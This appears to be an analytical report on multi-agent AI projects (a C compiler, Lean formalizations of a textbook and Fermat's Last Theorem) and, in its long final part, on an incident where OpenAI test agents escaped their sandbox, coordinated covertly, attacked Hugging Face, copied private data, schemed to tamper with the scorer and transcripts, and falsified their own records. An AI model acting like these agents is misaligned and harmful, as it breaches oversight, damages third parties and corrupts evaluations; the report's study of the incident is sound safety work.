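The Linux kernel was harder to divide among the agents because it is one large program that either works or doesn't. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

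Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that already handled Linux correctly. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in that selection. If it failed, the test could move some of the selected files back to GCC and try again. Six rounds of halving would find a single bad file among 64. Agents with different selections found different bugs, which they could fix at the same time. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

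Cursor's agents had a similar problem when Cursor required every change to be free of errors. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a single typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor responded by accepting a small, steady number of errors and trusting that some agent would soon fix each one.

### How good was the compiler?

The compiler called GCC for the first stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it compiled also ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimizations turned off. At first it also relied on GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Anthropic's documentation for the project, *CCC — Claude's C Compiler*, describes built-in replacements for both, but warns that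 Claude wrote nearly all of the text and that some of its claims may be false.

Regehr (2026), an outside expert whose research group makes tools that test compilers with random programs, cites an early trial in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one tool and 5 of 101 from another without reporting an error. After Regehr had OpenAI's Codex fix 11 bugs, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no further mistranslations.

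This partly answers Chris Lattner, a longtime compiler developer, who argued in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that the agents had optimized for passing tests and that the result would not generalize well beyond them. If 11 fixes were enough, the design was not hopelessly fitted to its tests, at least for the part of C that Regehr's tools cover. Regehr still considers the compiler useless to people who work on production compilers, even as a prototype.

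Lattner also noticed that the first major change to the repository already contained the compiler's basic structure, a standard textbook design. Sixteen copies of a model that has learned this design can agree on the boundaries between a compiler's parts without discussing them. The agents' similarity probably helped here, although in Anthropic's other experiments agents with identical ideas interfered with each other.

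*Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a different agent system from Carlini's that also produced a C compiler. It started with an almost empty repository and took 123.4 hours. The compiler passed all 220 reported cases in one test suite and 32 of 36 in another.

### What Carlini designed himself

Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but he did a lot of work to guide the agents. He set the goal, specified parts of the design, collected test suites and gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation. When he saw agents repeating a mistake, he wrote a test for it. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to block changes that broke working code.

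He also designed the tests around the agents' weaknesses. The tests printed only a few lines, because long output would fill an agent's context window. Agents can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, so he added a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so that together they covered all the tests.

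The agents chose their own tasks and recovered from ordinary bugs and merge conflicts. However, they did not solve the kernel problem on their own, so Carlini had to divide the work for them.

### A textbook in 30,000 runs

Researchers at Meta and two other institutions used version control for a larger project with more formal roles. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal et al., 2026) describes how agents translated a textbook of more than 500 pages on algebraic combinatorics into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. In one week, for roughly $100,000, the agents wrote 130,000 lines of Lean containing 5,900 declarations, such as definitions and theorems, and completed all 340 of the project's target theorems and definitions.

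A "sketcher" agent began each chapter by writing its definitions and theorems in Lean, with gaps in place of the proofs. "Prover" agents filled the gaps. Each pull request then went to two reviewers, one for the mathematics and one for code quality. If both approved and the whole project still compiled, the change joined a queue for merging. An agent that found a problem elsewhere could describe it in a text file, and a "maintainer" agent would work on it.

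The project took 30,046 agent runs, nearly half of which were reviews. Only 3,490 runs ended with merged work, or about one in five of the non-review runs. Runs cut off by technical failures and restarts accounted for about half of the input tokens. Another 4,668 runs stopped because they needed something that other agents had not finished. Agents often wrote down these dependencies without being told to, but the software did not use this information and put the blocked agents back in the queue.

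The worst trouble came from the definition of the Bender–Knuth involution, a rule for changing the entries in a table of numbers. The textbook takes five pages to define it and prove that it works. The agents wrote two versions, each wrong in a different way. Provers went ahead with any theorem that held for a faulty version. When a theorem was false, they left comments and counterexamples but did not trace the problem to the definition. Lean could not detect these errors because it checks whether a proof follows from a definition, not whether the definition matches the textbook.

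These agents communicated as Cohen and Levesque's theory of teamwork implies they should, but none took responsibility for the repair. Gloeckle and colleagues found that strict rules about documenting obstacles made this worse, turning the agents into "LLM bureaucrats" who explained why some distant issue prevented them from working. With looser rules, the agents showed more initiative but duplicated more code.

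As with the compiler, people intervened. The researchers adjusted the prompts and roles a handful of times. They also paused the run several times to have separate agents investigate what was blocking the remaining theorems, and a larger share of runs succeeded after that. The researchers deliberately did not study the proofs themselves.

### Why did the games go worse?

The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Opus 4.6 wrote the compiler and also did badly at merging its work on the games, while the older Opus 4.5 formalized the textbook. Models do matter, since Carlini had tried the compiler project with Opus 4.5 and it could not compile any large real program. But the games had several other disadvantages:

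| | Compiler | Textbook | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Five Claude models, including Opus 4.6 |
| Scale | 16 agents, two weeks | About 30,000 runs, one week | 10 to 80 agents, 12 hours |
| Target | Compile existing C programs, including Linux | 340 theorems and definitions from a book | An open-world fantasy game |
| Check on the result | Test suites and comparison with GCC | Lean and AI reviewers | No clear test of a good game |
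| Human design | Task claims, tests, some special roles | Roles, reviews, merge queue, changes during the run | Forum, repository, three sets of instructions |

Group size may explain some of the gap. The compiler team, with 16 agents, was close in size to the smallest of Anthropic's game groups, and larger groups of Opus 4.6 agents merged a much smaller share of their work. The compiler team also had far more time. Sixteen agents working nonstop for two weeks would total almost 5,400 agent-hours, compared with 960 for 80 agents working for 12 hours.

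The rules for merging also differed. In the games, an agent could abandon a pull request that ran into a conflict. A compiler agent had to merge the other agents' changes before submitting its own, and the textbook system returned a conflicting pull request to its author for up to ten rounds of revision. Both rules gave agents a reason to finish merging before they moved on.

A clear target also leaves agents fewer decisions to make together. The C language already defines what an "if" statement does, and the textbook states its theorems. Agents inventing a fantasy world have to make such decisions themselves.

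The kernel episode is the best evidence about the checker, because the model, the number of agents and the target all stayed the same. The agents already had a clear test of success, whether Linux worked, but it gave all 16 the same problem. They made progress again once the test gave each agent a different part of that problem.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) likewise argues that agents sharing a repository need ways to isolate, combine and verify their work, as well as assigned roles. This may be why naming a chief executive did so little for the games. Anthropic reports no version with task claims, a stricter merging rule or a ready-made test suite, any of which might have helped, even without making the games fun.

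## The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, done twice

A proof that a computer can check is an even clearer goal than a working compiler. In 2026, Anthropic had two groups of agents write such a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, a 129-page argument that relies on a large body of earlier results. Dozens of agents wrote the first computer-checked version in August, and 1,000 agents wrote another in November, this time without specialized software for organizing the work.

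Mathematicians call this kind of rewriting "formalization". A proof for human readers leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, but Lean, the language that the textbook project used, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems. An author who can't yet prove a statement may write "sorry" in place of the proof, which marks the gap and lets others build on the statement. Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that Lean code is important evidence that a theorem is correct, but that code written by AI needs further tests. Lean has also had a "soundness bug", a fault that can let it accept a false proof.

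### A graph of what remains to be proved

The agents' first attempts to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem failed. Anthropic reports that they had some early success, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University, adds that they also duplicated one another's work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from these attempts. The project succeeded after the agents moved to DAPLab's platform, Prove2Me, which came from the Columbia group of Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who started the project.

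Prove2Me keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements its proof relies on. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the graph with the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The conjecture says that if you choose more than half of the 2ⁿ corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one chosen corner has √*n* or more chosen neighbors. In four dimensions, any nine of the 16 corners include one with at least two neighbors among the other eight.

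An agent can submit a short Lean proof that derives this goal from four statements that nobody has proved yet. The graph then has five nodes:

| Node | What it states | What its proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Some chosen corner has at least √*n* chosen neighbors | The other four nodes |
| Eigenvalues | Half of the eigenvalues of a certain 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix are √*n*, and half are −√*n* | Nothing further |
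| Interlacing | Removing rows and columns from a matrix changes its eigenvalues only within certain limits | Nothing further |
| Neighbors | The largest number of neighbors in a network is at least the largest eigenvalue of its matrix | Nothing further |
| Entries | The nonzero entries of the 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ matrix mark the neighboring corners | Nothing further |

The goal follows from the other nodes in a few steps. Choosing 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners means keeping their rows and columns in the matrix and removing the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1. The original matrix's 2ⁿ⁻¹ largest eigenvalues all equal √*n*. Interlacing guarantees that after removing *k* rows and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue is at least as big as the original matrix's (*k* + 1)-th largest. Here *k* + 1 is 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least √*n*. The last two nodes use this bound to derive a fact about neighbors.

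An agent looking for work can ask for the unproved statements that are ready. All four smaller statements are ready, so four agents can take one each without downloading the goal. The goal itself needs no more work, because its proof is complete except for those four statements.

Suppose the agents prove everything but the statement about eigenvalues. Any agent can split that statement, for example into the claims that the matrix times itself is *n* times the identity matrix and that its diagonal entries add up to zero. These two claims are now the ready ones. Once agents have proved both, the platform marks the eigenvalue statement and the goal as proved.

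This arrangement makes agents less dependent on each other. An agent needs only the exact wording of the four smaller statements to prove the goal, and their proofs can come later. In the textbook project, by contrast, unfinished work had often stopped other agents.

Prove2Me makes every statement permanent because the approach works only if the wording never changes. Agents have to replace a faulty statement instead of editing it, and any agent can submit a disproof. When contributors formalized the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent's proof relied on a statement that a second agent disproved. The first agent then wrote a new version of the statement with the missing boundary condition, which completed that part of the proof.

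The platform also puts statements and proofs in separate files. Lean normally recompiles everything that depends on a changed file, and Chen and colleagues blame this for the single merge queue that slows large swarms. On Prove2Me, six agents on two consumer subscriptions formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms in 13 days. They wrote 151,000 lines, more than the earlier textbook project produced in 30,000 runs. However, the six agents used newer models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate the effect of the models from that of the platform.

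### Eleven days in August

The successful run began on August 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, reports that the agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They finished on August 17. The final theorem depends on 29,511 others, and the proof contains 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as many as Mathlib, the main community library.

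The agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need almost two years to write that much. Finishing in 11 days therefore required a team, though this doesn't prove that a single agent couldn't have done the job with more time.

Some work passed quickly between agents. On the tenth day, an agent handed over a problem estimated to take "weeks". Another agent finished a 7,300-line proof in two hours and 16 minutes, partly because it had already done the hard part for something else. Four minutes later, a third agent's theorem that needed this result was complete.

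Anyone could add a statement to the graph, even a false one that could never be proved. The agents therefore usually had others check that a statement was true before they worked on it. On the ninth day, they found a false statement, corrected it, and proved the entire branch that depended on it in less than three hours.

The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false lemma because it had argued for a particular case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to use the lemma in a proof. About an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a different lemma. The reviewer that had approved it rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction. Levesque and colleagues' definition of a joint goal implies this duty to tell the others. Claude chose most of the excerpts in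 the timeline, though, so they may make the agents look better than a random selection would.

At 10:00 pm on August 17, the agents proved the last open statement, and within seconds Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved. An agent told the staff that the theorem was only "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check", whereas AI Village's agents often announced success too early. Prove2Me checks each proof only against the wording of the statements it uses, so somebody still had to confirm that the pieces formed one complete proof.

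The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single Lean project. One outside program confirmed that the final statement was the intended one. Another, an independent version of Lean's core checker, accepted every part of the proof. Wrong intermediate definitions could have led the agents into dead ends but could not have changed the meaning of the final theorem, because it concerns only whole numbers.

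The agents still duplicated a lot of work. In an assessment about two weeks later, Claude estimated that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeated one from another file word for word. About a fifth of all lines in these files were copies, and more than 300 files contained the same basic lemma. The graph tracked 29,511 theorems but not the roughly 533,000 smaller lemmas that agents wrote inside individual proofs. Keeping the files separate let the agents work in parallel but also made it easy for them to prove the same small fact again.

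Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, called the result extraordinary. He told Anthropic that the proof has many layers and that AI formalizations are now robust enough to build on, so the proof isn't spam despite the repetition. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports Buzzard's view that people learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result, only what formalization can now do.

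### What people contributed

People chose the goal, wrote its one-line statement in Lean and built the harness. During the run, they occasionally offered encouragement or commented on priorities. Anthropic quotes two of Peng's instructions: "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". A human reviewer's remark also led an agent to work out which of the mathematician Barry Mazur's arguments the proof had followed. Apart from such comments, people wrote no mathematics or Lean during the run.

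Much more of the plan came from published mathematics than from the staff, so the agents did not have to discover why the theorem is true. The proof follows Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified account of Wiles's argument. Its opening follows the blueprint of Buzzard's project, and the agents adapted 106 files from that project and another one.

The agents had to turn an argument written for experts into tens of thousands of exact statements, decide which to attempt first, and change course when one turned out to be false or too hard. Their forecasts were poor. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem. By mid-afternoon the estimate was between a few days and a week, and they finished at about 9:40 that evening. The bad forecasts did little harm because the graph always had open statements to work on.

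### A thousand agents and a database

For the second run, Anthropic removed Prove2Me and the researcher's steering. Martin describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers, running on an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. The agents claimed tasks, exchanged notes and logged finished work in a shared Postgres database, ordinary software that lets many agents write at once. They submitted proofs to a shared Git repository, where a grader checked them.

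Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access. Anthropic had first run all the agents on one machine, but with about 100 agents it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power so often that staff had to stop or restart more than half of those runs. A group of agents can therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with how well they plan or communicate.

The agents received the following material and instructions:

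- The exact statements of the final theorem and 59 intermediate milestones, each with a one-line description in ordinary language.
- The definitions those statements use.
- A one-sentence sketch of the classical route to the proof.
- Forty-seven proved lemmas from the first run.
- A hierarchy. The lead was to split up the problem and assign the parts, while the helpers were to expect work from the lead and ask about unclear tasks.
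- Nineteen automatic reminders to the lead, or about one every hour and a half, which gave the remaining time and encouraged it to keep going.

Anthropic gave no other advice on how to prove the theorem or organize the team. The agents finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens as the first team and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
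| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Project state | Prove2Me's graph | Database and Git repository |
| Statements supplied by people | 1 | 60 |
| Steering during the run | Occasional priorities and encouragement | Automatic reminders only |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
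| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The second team was about nine times as fast, but it also had a different model, number of agents, software and starting material, so the speedup can't be credited to better coordination alone. The 59 milestones probably helped a lot, because they divided the proof before the agents started. The agents also had ready-made definitions, so they avoided the kind of error that had caused the worst trouble in the textbook project.

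A list of 60 statements still left most of the detailed planning to the agents. The finished proof averages about 31,000 lines per statement, so the lead and helpers had to divide the statements into much smaller pieces, assign them and combine the results. On paper, the lead's role resembled that of the chief executive in Anthropic's fantasy games, where the role made little difference. But this lead had exact targets to assign, a database for tracking them and a stronger model.

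DAPLab takes the first run as evidence that agents' working environment matters as much as the model. The second run qualifies that claim, because a newer model with a list of milestones managed without a specialized platform for mathematics. But its agents still had a shared place to record who was doing what, so the experiment doesn't show that better models can do without one. The failure of the first attempts is still the best evidence that agents need one, though comparing attempts before and after the switch is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

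### A bigger plan, and a proof without one

In October 2026, the company Axiom Math finished a formalization more than three times as long as the first Fermat proof. It covers the theorem that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

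These agents started with much more of a plan than either Fermat team. Axiom gave them a blueprint of the published proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) displays this blueprint as an interactive map. The project lists 100 milestones and credits 31 people.

Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where a published argument had a problem and the project took another route. A group that could only follow its blueprint would have stopped there. But the corrections during the first Fermat run are stronger evidence that the agents could repair a plan by themselves, because Axiom's staff directed the work here.

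OpenAI's agents worked on a problem with no published proof to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether smooth motion in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, with a version in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the team as 10,000 autonomous agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians.

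Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the effort on September 1, 2026, after its researchers heard rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems. OpenAI put an internal model to work on all the open prize problems. In a passage Willison quotes, OpenAI says the agents reached their solution to Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize and verify it. The work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many tokens as the first Fermat run.

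These totals don't measure how much the agents depended on one another. Millions of messages could come from thousands of agents trying different ideas until one succeeds nearly alone, much as Anthropic's agents searched for security flaws. They could also come from agents building a proof out of many partial results, which would require far more coordination.

The source of the central idea is also in dispute. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and a colleague, Levent Alpöge, were using a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations. Knowing which method to try would have helped the agents a lot, but it would have been much less of a plan than the 60 exact statements Anthropic gave its second team.

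## The Hugging Face incident: agents that organized themselves

Anthropic gave its 1,000 agents a theorem to prove, a lead agent and a database. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a group without any of these. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own task in a test of hacking ability, but they found a way to exchange messages. Between July 8 and 13, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems, copied private data and falsified small parts of the records of their own actions.

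*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning.

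### Impossible tasks and a shared repository

In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Some tasks are impossible because the flaw provides no way to reach the flag. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

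OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. All of them could install software from the same internal repository, where some found traces of other agents' downloads. They could also create folders there and put messages in the folder names.

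Agents had used this repository to communicate before. In May, during training, one agent that lacked a file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. On June 27, OpenAI staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the repository as a message board, but decided not to stop the run. The agents' heavy use crashed the repository on July 4. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the old messages, and resumed the tests on July 7. Agents were leaving each other messages again within about a day.

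### From a request for help to an attack

Late on July 8, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use produced an output that the rest of the program ignored. It posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One of them suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task, and another later confirmed that it worked. (Other agents had started a separate board about five hours earlier, but it never became popular.)

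The agents now had their answers but thought they couldn't use them, because their instructions said they would fail if they got the flag other than through the intended flaw. From the paper describing ExploitGym, they concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts for this. They called an agent "poisoned" if the calculated flag appeared in its transcript, since the scorer might find it there. Agents with different tasks therefore all needed a way to make the scorer accept a flag they had obtained by cheating. Nobody had assigned them this goal; it grew out of work already under way, as Malone and Crowston say goals sometimes do.

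On the morning of July 9, the founding agent handed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer organized work on three approaches: replacing the programs under attack with easier ones, tampering with the scoring, and tampering with the transcripts. This work made up most of the board's activity until the attack began.

The attack started as a side project. The founding agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful records of other agents' attempts at similar tasks. It asked whether anyone could get access. About a day later, on July 10, another agent took up the request, found working login credentials and shared them. Others spent the rest of the day asking for access to private datasets and working around obstacles.

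Early on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials also found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it. A third dropped its own project, alerted the others and set up a place on the board to organize the attack. Hundreds of agents had switched to the attack by around noon. At about 4:00 pm, one agent gained much deeper access and soon became one of the coordinators. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't", as quoted in *Deviant Machines*, a later study of such incidents.

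At about 1:30 am on July 12, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know why. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued without these coordinators. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents downloaded Hugging Face's private source code early on July 13.

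Hugging Face locked the agents out later that day. One agent noticed that its credentials no longer worked and told the others that this part of the project could not continue. Levesque and colleagues' definition of a joint goal would require it to tell them. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20.

### Handing over work and handing it out

The handover on July 9 let the work outlast the founding agent, which a single agent's memory file can't do. The successor introduced itself, said it had the same task and plenty of budget left, and asked for the founding agent's notes. The founding agent sent an encoded file of findings and current projects. The file showed that others had already inspected a certain piece of code, so the successor didn't need to.

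The successor then tried to get other agents to divide up the work. It reasoned that the board could support a broad coalition but that there were "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted one often passed parts of it on to others. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the successor. A sample this small is compatible with a true share from about 17% to 48%.

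The successor was influential, but it sent only roughly 20% of all assignments on July 9 and about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents in the Hugging Face attack specialized in what they called "lanes". At least two coordinators assigned other agents to lanes, but agents could also pick their own. As soon as one agent discovered the board, it considered joining a group working on resets, which restart an agent's computing environment from an earlier state.

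Most agents seem to have joined the attack without an order. The investigators had a model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and list their apparent reasons. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
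| Explore opportunistically | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, information about an opportunity mattered more than anyone's authority. The board worked somewhat like a blackboard system, except that no control component decided which agent acted next.

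Delegation often produced no results. The successor assigned one agent to find out what caused the resets, and that agent made little progress. The successor also asked agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the programs in the test, though it acknowledged that the two were probably separate. The agents found no connection, and the successor seems to have lost interest in the attack.

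Agents also repeated one another's work. At least three agents seem to have solved a technical problem before another agent announced a solution that many others then adopted. The three had not posted easy-to-use code and instructions, which may be why their solutions didn't spread. One of them apparently crashed its own run about 22 seconds after succeeding.

### Holds, vetoes and mailboxes

No agent had authority over all the others, so they needed rules for shared files and tools. An agent could claim to be the "owner" of a file or tool, or post HOLD to ask others to leave it alone. It could also announce a plan and give the others time to post VETO.

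In one case these rules worked well. A team kept a modified program in a shared location, and only agent B, its owner, was supposed to change it. The program disappeared, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy and tested it, but hesitated to break the rule that only B could write there. D looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, then announced a countdown, which gave the others a chance to object. No one did, so D restored the program. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and posted that it was holding its own changes. D had done a stuck partner's job, which is one of the signs of a shared intention.

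A veto could even stop an agent from doing something harmful. One agent requested the board's consent to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. Another agent, which had found the Hugging Face credentials, vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed.

But another agent proposed a riskier action and allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes. When nobody replied in time, it took the silence as permission. Another agent found that somebody had overwritten its files despite its posted HOLD, so its next job would run the wrong code. Another kept respecting a hold while noting that many agents were violating it. The board could not enforce any of these rules. In the C compiler project, by contrast, Git rejected a second claim to the same task.

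The agents also had to deal with a large number of messages. At first, everything went into one list, and by the evening of July 9 its table of contents alone took up 14 megabytes. One agent created a mailbox for itself and announced it, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent independently created its own. Minutes afterward, it tried to leave a message in a partner's mailbox and found that the partner didn't have one. The partner wrote to the second agent's mailbox about five hours later. Other agents then copied the practice, and one of their mailboxes eventually held 124 entries.

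The agents paid much more attention to each other than agents on Moltbook did. Wijk and colleagues counted 24,778 messages that addressed or answered a particular agent, using a strict rule that probably missed many others. Messages that shared information or ideas, including replies, outnumbered explicit coordination messages, such as plans, claims and holds, by about ten to one.

Anyone could post under any name, which made orders unreliable. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted action. Within about an hour, agents were signing important messages with a code that only the holder of a secret key could produce. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. The signatures helped only if recipients checked them, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without doing so.

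### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent could not observe the scorer's activity in time to use the information itself, because the scorer ran only after the agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. One agent realized that others could still benefit if it left behind a "tripwire", a small program that would report the scorer's activity to the board. Doing so would not benefit the agent, and could make it fail its task if the tripwire was faulty.

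Several agents tried this on July 9. Some set off their own tripwires by mistake and apologized for the false alarms. A few got genuine signals but could tell little more from them than that something had read the flag. The idea then faded until the successor revived it by assigning agents to recruit volunteers who had little budget left. Many attempts failed on July 10. Early on July 11, one volunteer, with technical help from at least half a dozen agents, reported the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Later agents used this to improve their tripwires. The agent that had first proposed the idea removed its own tripwire minutes before submitting because it thought the risk was too high.

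Although small, this result is some of the best evidence that the agents depended on one another. It required an idea from one agent, early trials by others, a coordinator that read the reports, a recruiter and a volunteer. The agents that could use the result were different from those that had taken the risk.

Recruiters could be pushy. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that would probably ruin its own task, then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent argued that the first was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent decided to keep its promise, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it did. An agent with a very large remaining budget also worried about giving up its chance, but concluded "Sacrifice rational".

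A poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting the flag, because OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had found it. But poisoned agents expected to fail, so the volunteers often thought they were giving up very little.

### False theories and a failed plan

The agents corrected some of their mistakes. When one reported on July 9 that its environment had crashed and reset, others became interested because a reset might load their modified programs. One agent volunteered to trigger a reset, announced its experiment and sent no more messages. Over the next ten minutes, the others concluded that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

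Agents also proposed that memory errors caused the resets, but dropped this theory after others reported resets without heavy memory use. Another agent decided from very little data that resets came at regular intervals and told a team to prepare for the next one. The prediction was wrong, and others quickly said so. A later agent made a similar forecast from two large waves of resets and persuaded others to rush their experiments, but no wave came when it expected one. Finally, an agent set up automatic monitoring, which recorded when resets happened and probably revealed a minor detail of how they worked.

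The agents never corrected their belief about the scorer, and they spent days working on a problem that did not exist. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI found that most agents already had the correct flag, and it called their effort "a failed metagame". In a passage quoted by EHO Musings, OpenAI adds that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

The mistake was reasonable, since the agents' instructions supported it. It was also hard to correct, because an agent that submitted the calculated flag could not tell the others afterwards whether it had passed. The successor's tripwire project was partly an attempt to find this out, and it was the right experiment to try. Unlike the AI Village agents that searched for o3's mailing list, these agents had nobody telling them they were wrong.

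By July 13, the agents had not found a general way to trick the scorer they imagined. They had built modified versions of many programs but never got the test to use them. The attack had given them private data from Hugging Face but apparently nothing that helped with the scorer.

Wijk and colleagues still think the group reached some milestones that even a long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction, so the seven hundred participants may not have done seven hundred agents' worth of useful work. OpenAI attributes the main confirmed chain of the intrusion to a single agent, while Wijk and colleagues credit its early breakthroughs to different agents. On either account, a few agents made the decisive discoveries, and many others reproduced them, extended them or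 looked for ways to use them.

### An investigation that relied on AI

The transcripts were often millions of tokens long, so the investigators read only small parts themselves and had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the analysis, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

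More worryingly, the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the resulting anecdotes may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". They also can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately misled them, since agents running on the same model took part in the attack. They had the model search all the transcripts for large joint projects and team structures but ran out of time to study much of what it found, so the examples of teamwork may be unusually good ones.

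The records were nearly complete. When the investigators picked 100 messages at random, the analysis agents traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and found a likely source for six more. The number of agents and messages is therefore more certain than how well the agents worked together. Hundreds of agents clearly turned to Hugging Face within hours of one agent's discovery, but it is much less clear how many contributed anything the others needed.

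### Had training taught them to collaborate?

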